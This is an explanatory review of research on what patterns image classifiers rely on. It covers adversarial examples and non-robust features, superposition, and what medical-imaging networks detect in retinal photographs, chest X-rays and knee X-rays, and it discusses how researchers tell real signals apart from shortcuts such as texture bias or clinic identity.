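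Such mixtures can't explain the fixed-target result, because the attack would change only the useless part, and the new network would link the robust part to the wrong label. But their existence means that meeting the formal definition is weak evidence that a network has found a hidden signal. Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a fragile one that matches it on all the real data.

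### Do other ways of training find them?

Networks can also learn from images without labels (self-supervised learning). In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar activations to two altered copies of one picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion modelling, it learns to remove noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under all of these methods, as natural images do.

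They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the 2019 recipe and trained networks on each by four methods, the three above and ordinary training with labels. To measure how much each network had learned, they put a simple classifier on top of it and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached from the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version, even though the two versions are about equally good for ordinary training. Patterns taken from a contrastive network also transferred poorly to a different training method. Another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy from them, but a network trained with labels reached only 18.7%.

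Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods. When Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive objective, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas attacking classification directly lowered it to 0.8%. A simplified contrastive attack lowered accuracy to 33.2%, so the separation is partial. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

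This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Training without labels doesn't particularly favour keeping a faint pattern, because filling in missing patches or matching two crops depends mostly on the visible content. In the non-robust images, that content comes from an unrelated picture. A pattern can predict the label on new photographs, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues claimed, even if only networks trained with labels learn it. The results do show that these patterns are much less central to the images than shapes and colours are.

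### Fragments of visible things

A hidden pattern need not be separate from the visible ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish three types:

- Type A features are robust and respond to things people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small pieces of those things, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which look meaningless in isolation.
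- Type C features are non-robust and respond to accidents of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible object.

To look for type B, they trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, so that only non-robust features would help predict the new labels. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt with a robust network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the hidden patterns were all type C, the networks should do no better than chance.

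On nine groups of ImageNet photographs, networks trained with fixed targets scored 22% to 24% on the rebuilt images, about twice the 11% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, they scored only 11% to 14%, compared with 10% from guessing. Robust features lower these scores, so Springer and colleagues treat the scores as a minimum for what type B features contribute.

The test depends on the rebuilt images being free of independent fragile patterns, which is doubtful because Crawford and colleagues later found that such images still contain non-robust features. They take this as further evidence of entanglement, since no filter could separate robust features from fragile ones if the robust features were themselves built out of fragile pieces. But type C patterns that the filter missed would produce the same scores. Entanglement is plausible, and it would make the hidden patterns less mysterious,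 since a fragment such as a whisker is a familiar concept. However, these experiments can't show what share of the hidden patterns are fragments of visible things.

### Interference between stored features

A newer account is based on how networks store features. A layer with 768 units can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks can store more features than they have units by letting the features' directions overlap, which they called superposition. Each feature then interferes slightly with the others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where only a few features are present at once, but an adversary can produce combinations of features that never occur naturally.

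Suppose one feature's direction overlaps by 0.2 with each of 100 others. If an adversary raises each of those 100 by 0.05, the first feature's reading rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, as if that feature were fully present. The changes would look like noise, because the 100 features have nothing in common except the way the network stores them.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. When the features were made rarer, the networks packed in more of them and mostly became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a realistic image classifier, so their evidence there is indirect. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately, which is consistent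 with those networks having less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack also raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derives the attack that should work best on a simple linear network with input weights W and class directions w. To move an input from class j to class k, the attack changes it in proportion to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). Actual attacks matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the classes no longer interfered, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

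The same toy networks offer another explanation of transfer. When the input features were independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. Strong correlations between the features led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, and transfer rose to 98%. So an attack can fool many networks because they arrange their features in the same way. Transfer is therefore weaker evidence for a faint signal in the photographs than it seemed in 2019.

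This applies less to real classifiers that have more dimensions for representing their classes. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. With two dimensions for the ten classes, interference predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes (correlation 0.89), but the network classified only 58.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

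The superposition account is compatible with real hidden signals. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images because the alterations contain interfering combinations of individually useful features, although they did not test this. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) makes the link more direct. In toy networks, adversarial training made the network drop some features, which had interfered with others more than the ones it kept. The paper identifies the dropped features with the non-robust features described in 2019. If that is right, whether a feature is fragile depends partly on what else the network is storing, and the same regularity could be robust in a network with more capacity.

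### Signal, noise or artefact

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner adds a third option to bugs and features. Some of the patterns that networks use may be artefacts, which come from the way the network processes an image but still predict the right answer. Buckner compares them to lens flares. A flare in a photograph gives good information about where the light was and how strong it was, but nobody standing in the scene would have seen the flare, because the lens produced it.

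A second example comes from the Fourier transform. When a sum of waves approximates a signal that jumps suddenly, it overshoots just beside the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. The overshoot is excellent for locating the jump but misleading about the signal's height there, so whether to use it depends on what someone wants to know.

Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. A scientist who ignored these contrasts would not understand the birds' mating displays. The proposal is to use three kinds of evidence together before relying on hidden patterns in science:

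1. Sort the patterns into types and find out what causes each. Engineers did this with the checkerboard textures in early AI-generated images, which they traced to one setting in the network and then largely removed.
2. Look for the same pattern with methods that have different weaknesses. A pattern that appears whatever the design and training method is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.
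3. Try to change something in the world by means of the pattern. If a hidden pattern in proteins told chemists how to produce a particular fold, it would be hard to call it a mere artefact.

By these standards the patterns in CIFAR-10 have a mixed record. Crawford and colleagues have begun to study their types and causes. On the second test, the patterns carry over to other network designs but mostly not to networks trained without labels. The third test has hardly begun, because every experiment so far has changed pictures of things such as cats rather than the things themselves. This may not matter much for a collection of tiny photographs, but it would for a drug or a diagnosis.

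### What people can pick up

Several experiments suggest that people respond slightly to the alterations, although the whole dispute assumes that they don't. In an early one that Buckner describes, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool a group of image classifiers and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. Participants chose between two categories, such as cat and dog, and made more mistakes on the altered photographs. Turning the alteration upside down before adding it largely removed the effect, so degraded image quality alone didn't explain the mistakes. However, these alterations were fairly large, and people with time to look still named the right animal.

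Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed participants images that look like nonsense to people but that networks label with high confidence, and asked them to guess which label a computer had given. With two labels to choose from, participants picked the computer's about three-quarters of the time. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks identify what something *looks like* roughly as people do, but have no way to distinguish this from what it *is*.

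Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the results and found the agreement much weaker and more variable than it had sounded. It depended on which images and alternative labels the experimenters chose. When participants had to pick from all 48 labels, they agreed with the network far less than half the time, though more often than the 2% expected from guessing. For images made by some other standard methods, people and networks did not agree at all. The images are also full of visible texture and colour, so the experiments provide little evidence about faint patterns.

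Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether people can perceive these patterns. They showed participants two copies of a photograph, for example of a vase, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and gave them unlimited time to choose which looked more like a cat. The copies looked virtually identical, but participants picked the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than two levels out of 255.

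The effect on people is tiny compared with the effect on machines. A three-level attack cut the accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network from 94.1% to 3.7%. A two-level alteration slightly biases people's forced choices between two copies, but nobody mistakes the vase for a cat. The measures also differ, since a forced choice can reveal a sensitivity far too weak to change what people would say they saw.

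Even so, the result may be evidence that the patterns are real, because the human visual system seems to register some of the same alterations as the attacked networks. It shares no weights, design or training method with them, so it is the kind of independent instrument that Buckner asks for. But because of the leak that Goh measured, an alteration towards "cat" may contain an extremely faint version of ordinary cat-like shapes. The choice rates alone can't show whether participants are responding to those shapes or to the patterns the networks use.

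Feather and colleagues (2023) started from noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer of a network produced nearly the same activations as it did for a natural image, so later layers processed the two almost identically. If people and networks ignored the same details, people should have recognised the adjusted image. When the chosen layer was late in the network, people mostly couldn't, and other networks often failed too. This suggests that much of what a network treats as equivalent is specific to that network. People more easily recognised images made from adversarially trained networks.

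### What is left of the 2019 account

The evidence supports the central claim that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict their labels, and that networks learn these patterns but people don't notice them. The fixed-target experiment is still the best evidence for this. Its result held up in the leakage test and in an independent replication, and neither Nakkiran's bugs nor Wallace's copying explains it. Changing the training data can also change how fragile a network is, although the robust datasets of 2019 give much less protection than adversarial training does.

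Other claims have become narrower. Adversarial examples are a mixture of useful patterns and bugs, and when the changes are very small, most may be bugs. Some of the accuracy in the random-target experiment came from faint versions of visible features. Transfer has at least one other possible cause. The patterns are useful mainly to networks trained with labels. "Imperceptible" can now mean only that people don't notice an alteration, since it can still shift their choices slightly.

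The experiments haven't established where the patterns come from. A pattern could be a fragment of fur, a trace of the camera or a by-product of the network's processing. Any of these could help classify new CIFAR-10 photographs, so the accuracy scores can't distinguish between them.

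## What do medical-imaging models detect that doctors do not?

The source of a hidden pattern is easier to trace in medical scans than in small photographs of cats and ships, because researchers can measure the anatomy in a scan, check it against the patient's records and test the network at another hospital. The results that surprised doctors most were that networks can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina and self-reported race from an X-ray. Researchers have explained part of the signal for sex in terms of features that people can measure and learn to recognize, but they have only narrowed down the possible sources of the signal for race.

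### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors examine the retina with fundus photographs, which are colour pictures of the back of the eye. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million of these photographs to predict risk factors for heart disease. The network also predicted the patient's sex, with an AUC of 0.97.

Ophthalmologists knew of no visible difference that would allow this. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra et al., 2020) lists some guesses by the researchers' colleagues, from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara.

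Other researchers replicated the result. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network using a Google service that requires no coding. Trained on 173,819 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the network reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which uses a different camera model, accuracy fell to 78.6%.

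Disease seems to explain most of that fall. At Moorfields, the network correctly classified 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, nearly the same as in the Biobank, but only 69.4% of eyes with a damaged one. The similar accuracy on healthy eyes makes it unlikely that the network depends on a quirk of one camera. The fall for damaged eyes suggests that the fovea matters, although these eyes may differ in other ways too. The network also correctly classified 77.0% of the Biobank photographs that specialists had set aside as too poor to assess.

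Dieck and colleagues trained their own network, which was 82.9% accurate, and used it to test several explanations, including a genetic one. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a patchy pattern in the light-sensitive cells. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so can't have this pattern, but the network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of their eyes as female.

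The researchers then slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc changed the score strongly in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half. They marked the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes and positions overlapped too much between the sexes to distinguish them. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently, they noticed that the angles between the main blood vessels differed between the sexes.

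Yamashita and colleagues had already found the same difference by measuring features chosen from knowledge of the eye. Their combined measurements of vessel angles, disc shape and colour gave an AUC of 0.78. Dieck and colleagues taught the vessel angles to 210 people in an online quiz, but the average score was only 54%. Dieck's team concluded that the network also used features that "remain unknown or even unconceivable to us".

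### From heat maps to measurable features

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, treated pictures of the network's workings as a source of guesses, which they then tested on eyes the network had never processed. They worked in four steps:

1. Train a network on photographs of healthy eyes. It reached an AUC of 0.66 on test images from one source and 0.73 on those from another.
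2. Study saliency maps, along with photographs that a program had altered to make the network's "male" or "female" score rise. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these observations, write down 14 specific differences to measure.
3. Measure all 14 in 100 new photographs and keep those that differ between the sexes.
4. Measure the survivors again in another 400 photographs, with a stricter statistical threshold to allow for testing several at once.

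Four guesses failed in step 3. Men's optic discs were not reliably brighter or sharper-edged, and vessels did not reliably cover more of either of the two quarters of the retina nearest the nose. Delavari and colleagues carried nine guesses forward and confirmed five. Vessel coverage of the macula also passed the usual threshold in step 3, but their final results do not include it. The effect sizes below are the gap between the male and female averages, divided by the typical spread within each sex.

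| Predicted difference in men's eyes | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More nodes (junctions and ends) in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
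| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel coverage, lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Smaller vessel-free area around the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| More vessel coverage overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every effect shrank on the second test, most by more than two-thirds. This is common when researchers pick the largest differences from a small sample, because some of those differences are large by chance. Without the fourth step, the team would have reported a larger optic disc as one of the clearest signs of a male eye.

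The next experiment tested whether people could use the features. In each of 100 trials, 26 ophthalmologists saw one male and one female retina side by side and chose the male one. They scored 51.6%, which is not reliably different from guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation of the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they scored 65.9%. Thirty-one people who had never worked with retinal images improved from 52.0% to 66.2%, so years of clinical experience gave no advantage.

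The ophthalmologists improved by about 14 percentage points, but they still chose wrongly about a third of the time. The effect size was 2.63, which is very large by the usual standards, because the average gain was large compared with the differences between participants.

### How much of the accuracy do the features explain?

The effect sizes allow a rough estimate of how well these features distinguish the sexes. If a feature follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both sexes, an effect size of d gives an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best single feature, the number of nodes, has an effect size of 0.30 and so an AUC of about 0.58. If all five features were independent, their combined effect size would be the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.55, which gives an AUC of about 0.65. The real figure is probably lower because the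 features are not independent. A retina with more branches also tends to have more nodes and a greater total vessel length.

The trained doctors' 65.9% can be compared directly with these figures, because an AUC is also the chance of ranking a male image above a female one. The doctors therefore did about as well as the five features should allow, and almost as well as the network (AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73). Delavari and colleagues take this as consistent with people having learned to use all the information the network used. But people could score as well as the network while using different features. Participants might also have learned other cues from the practice pairs, and the study can't rule this out because no group practised without the presentation.

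The larger networks are much further ahead of the five features. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an effect size of 2.66, nearly five times the features' combined figure. Poplin and colleagues trained on about 540 times as many photographs as Delavari and colleagues, and their network presumably learned features that the small one did not. The confirmed features therefore explain much of a weak network's performance but only a small part of a strong one's. Adding the vessel angles would help, but probably not enough to explain the rest, since people who learned them scored 54% on single photographs, equivalent to about 56% on pairs.

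In a 2025 follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues applied the first half of the method to diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the vessels of the retina. They trained networks to tell patients' sex from retinal images, matching the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. The networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75 after training on only 2,071 images.

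The saliency maps mostly highlighted the macula in women's eyes, while in men's eyes they highlighted the optic disc and the vessels further out. Delavari and colleagues suggest that women with the disease may be more prone to swelling of the macula, and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels. If so, doctors might need to screen men and women differently.

So far this is only a guess. The 2025 study included nothing like the two rounds of measurement that eliminated most of the guesses in 2023, and a saliency map can't show whether a lesion in the macula matters, or which one. The 2023 paper also describes an earlier network that relied mostly on the optic disc for "male" and on the macula for "female". That description doesn't mention diabetes, so the split may have nothing to do with the disease.

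### Race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one, and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. On chest X-rays, the networks had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 at the hospitals that supplied the training images and 0.91 to 0.98 at other hospitals. Other networks separated Black from White patients with AUCs of up to 0.96 on chest CT scans, about 0.9 on X-rays of the hand and neck, and 0.81 on mammograms.

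Radiologists had generally assumed that a patient's race could not be identified from a chest X-ray. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested this by giving 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging. The radiologists identified patients' sex fairly well, but were barely better than chance at identifying race. A probe on the activations of CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays without any labels for race, identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. However, the radiologists had no training for the task, and 15 minutes of training made a large difference in the retina study.

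Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations by predicting race from each one alone, without the image.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnosed diseases | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.65 at most |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |

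They also held some of these factors roughly constant. Among patients of similar body-mass index, the networks still had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the AUC for Black patients was 0.95. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include the bones, hardly changed the results, although some bone may have remained.

These tests rule out each factor as the main explanation, but not as a contributor. Body-mass index leaves out how fat and muscle are distributed, which an X-ray partly shows. Disease could also matter more than the table implies. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on patients with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. That could be because disease had been helping the network, or because balancing the groups left fewer images to learn from.

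*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports an AUC of 0.95 for predicting race from mammograms, compared with 0.81 in 2022. Breast density and age predict race poorly, so they explain even less of the newer result than of the earlier one.

### A signal with no particular place

The signal is also hard to destroy. Gichoya and colleagues filtered out the broad shapes in chest X-rays until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, and the networks still predicted race well. The networks also predicted race well from the broad shapes alone, until the blurring became severe. They did better than chance even on images of four by four pixels. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80.

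The team also could not find the signal in one part of the body. Networks did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, but best with the whole image. When the team divided the X-ray into a three-by-three grid, removing any one square made little difference. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a single square as with the full image.

Saliency maps fail when clues are redundant in this way. If each of the nine squares contains the same clue, the network can still use the other eight when one is covered. Its output hardly changes, so each square appears unimportant when tested alone. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that their saliency maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

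Some signals have no specific location in the image. If one group's X-rays were slightly brighter on average, every pixel would contribute equally to the prediction, and an accurate saliency map would be the same colour all over. For retinal images, saliency maps did highlight the optic disc and the vessels, where people could look for something to measure.

### Brightness, machines and settings

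Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, found a signal that models detect and doctors do not. They replaced each of 298,827 chest X-rays with a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Scrambling an X-ray's pixels would not change this count, so it contains no shapes. A program that used only these counts distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.77.

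This helps explain why cropping and covering parts of the image did so little, since any large enough piece of an X-ray has its own mix of greys. But the mix of greys can't be the only signal, because 0.77 is well short of 0.97, and the networks could still predict race after filtering out the broad shapes, which removes most of the information about overall brightness. The shades of grey also depend on both the patient's body and the machine, the exposure and the software that processes the image, so the counts don't show what causes this part of the signal.

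Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings for taking and processing the images influenced networks' predictions of race in two widely used collections of chest X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe the direction from which the X-ray was taken as a major factor. Hospitals often X-ray very sick patients in bed, with the beam entering from the front, while for patients who can stand it usually enters from the back. If one racial group in a collection has more bedside X-rays, a network can use the difference in view to predict race.

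Gichoya and colleagues had argued against the idea that X-ray settings explain how models predict race. They said that in two of their collections, all patients had their X-rays taken in the same places and by the same process, "presumably independently of race". Lotter's results undermine that presumption, and adjusting for the settings also reduced a known tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease in underserved groups. But settings are unlikely to be the full explanation. Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital could still predict race, and networks trained at one hospital could do so with images from another. If the cause were purely technical, the technical differences would have to vary with race in much the same way everywhere, and CT scans and mammograms might need a different explanation.

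Sutariya and Petersen measured how much information about race a network retains when it is trained only to diagnose disease. They trained such a network, then trained a probe to predict race from its activations. The probe's AUC was 0.64 on images from the original hospital and 0.62 on images from another. Both are much lower than 0.97, partly because the network was trained on a different task and partly because the researchers had already taken precautions, such as using only frontal views.

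Sutariya and Petersen then tried three ways of preparing the images. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race AUC at the second hospital from 0.62 to 0.57, but also lowered the diagnosis AUC from 0.74 to 0.70. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs lowered the race AUC to 0.59 and left the diagnosis AUC almost unchanged. Boosting local contrast did not help. They recommend cropping, but the benefit is small, and none of the methods clearly reduced the race signal at the original hospital.

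A network that retains some information about race may not use it to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues, who found that models trained to detect a disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs. The diagnostic training had apparently added little information about race.

*AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, August 2026) still described the exact mechanism as unclear. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* suggests that it may be related to differences in general health. That would fit a diffuse signal, but it is hard to reconcile with the high AUC among patients with no visible disease.

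Models may identify race by combining many weak clues. A social category is unlikely to have one physical sign, but it can correlate weakly with many things, including body build, illness, past living conditions and the hospital's equipment. Under the same assumptions as the retina calculation, about 45 independent clues, each only as predictive as the diagnosed diseases (AUC 0.61), would together give an AUC of 0.97. Tested individually, each would look like a failed explanation. This account is consistent with the evidence, but nobody has shown that it is true. No one has yet listed measurable features for race and confirmed them on new scans, as Delavari and colleagues did for sex.

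### Pain that standard grading misses

In both of these cases, the network predicted something the patient could have told the doctor. A 2021 study of knee X-rays addressed a question that they couldn't settle by talking. Radiologists use a standard scale to grade the severity of osteoarthritis, which wears away the joints, but Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than others with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage in the knee that the scale misses. Researchers had developed the scale decades earlier in white British populations.

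The researchers trained a network to predict how much pain each patient reported. Networks are usually trained to reproduce radiologists' grades, but then they also learn to miss whatever the grades miss. The researchers trained theirs on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients.

Before any adjustment, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average, on a scale where the typical spread between patients was about 16 points. Comparing patients with the same radiologist's grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade explained only 9% of it. Comparing patients with the same network score reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the score explained 43%. The X-rays therefore seem to contain evidence of physical causes of pain that the standard grade leaves out.

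The network's score may partly reflect patients' race. If the network could recognise Black patients from their X-rays and had learned that they report more pain, adjusting for its score would shrink the racial gap in pain without revealing anything about their knees. Race can't be all the score measures, because the researchers found that it also predicted pain among patients of the same race.

In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so it had almost no opportunity to learn a link between being Black and being in pain. Its score still explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. They may have done better because they learned about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients,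 because they recognised race, or both.

The network predicts any one person's pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the standard grade. Even so, the choice of measure could affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The researchers estimated that if doctors used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. They had no data on whether those patients would benefit.

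They also could not identify which features of the knee the network relied on. The standard grade and other features that radiologists commonly measure accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's scores. The remaining 27% must include some noise but may also include signs of painful damage that radiologists do not yet know to look for.

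## How is a real signal told apart from a shortcut?

Researchers have trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people have pain and whether they avoid beer, which nobody thinks a knee can show. Both kinds of network did better than chance on held-back images from the same source, so researchers need other tests to tell a discovery from a shortcut. Most of these tests require some idea of what the network might be using.

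### Similar data and changed conditions

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. In a toy example, they trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other places, because it had learned where stars appear rather than what they look like.

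The first test used data drawn at random from the same source as the training examples (independent and identically distributed data). The second used data that differ from the training examples in some systematic way (out-of-distribution data). At least three rules pass the first test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. The second test exposes only rules that depend on what the researchers changed. For example, varying the size of the shapes would expose a network that counts pixels, but not one that relies on location.

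Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right thing to learn. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have clear expectations. That is a problem for hidden features, because people have no expectations about a pattern they have never noticed. The 2020 paper counts some nearly invisible patterns in photographs as shortcuts, but its definition does not depend on visibility, so a faint pattern that still predicts well when conditions change is not a shortcut.

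Animals use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues relay a story about rats that found their way through a maze by the smell of its paint. The rats had seemed to be using small differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared.

### Texture and shape

For several years, texture was the best-known example in image recognition. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and neural networks on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

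The training data seemed to be the main reason. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the right category in its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a network could do fairly well without learning overall shapes. When the researchers repainted the photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless, the top-five accuracy of a similar network was only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose shape 81% of the time.

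Later work found faults in the test. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons that were themselves outlines. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images did. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let networks choose from all their labels instead of a short list. The networks named the intended shape in 4% of the pictures and the intended texture in 21%, on average, so the reported preference came from a minority of answers.

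Burgert and colleagues instead damaged one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away texture, or cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy local shape. The table shows the share of original accuracy kept by each network and by the group of people.

| | Texture smoothed | Local shape scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
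| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 93% | 65% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 95% | 76% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because, by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while scrambling left less than a fifth of the shape. The 28% figure therefore doesn't prove that the basic ResNet-50 relied more on shape. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they suggest that newer training methods have brought networks much closer to people.

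Other recent results mostly agree. On a revised test with purer examples of each cue, Kim and colleagues found that several versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were biased towards shape, and that an ordinary ResNet-50 had no clear bias. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models are more biased towards shape than traditional convolutional networks are. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks mostly classified images with conflicting cues by texture, and that adding language to the training shifted them towards shape. Some vision models are therefore still biased towards texture, but this is no longer true of vision models in general.

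Texture can be a real signal rather than a shortcut. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied heavily on it, and fields and residential areas may differ mainly in texture.

### Beans and beer

People can see texture, but Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) studied shortcuts that nobody would notice by looking. They trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study whose participants had also answered questions about their diet. They used over 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The networks predicted which patients avoided refried beans with an AUC of 0.63, and which avoided beer with an AUC of 0.73. An AUC of 0.73 does not mean that the network was right about 73% of patients.

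One likely cue is the clinic. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, showed that a ResNet-18 could identify the clinical centre where an X-ray was taken with over 95% accuracy, and that patients differed considerably between centres. Suppose two clinics are the same size, and 30% of patients avoid beer at one and 70% at the other. A network that identifies the clinic perfectly and uses no other information will predict beer drinking with an AUC of 0.70.

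The networks could also learn the year of the X-ray and the make of the machine. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research* adds race and sex. The machine leaves an artefact in the image, but a person's sex affects the body. If men and women differ in how often they drink beer, a real difference between male and female knees will help to predict beer drinking. The same feature can be a real signal of sex and a shortcut for diet, so a feature with a basis in anatomy may still be a shortcut.

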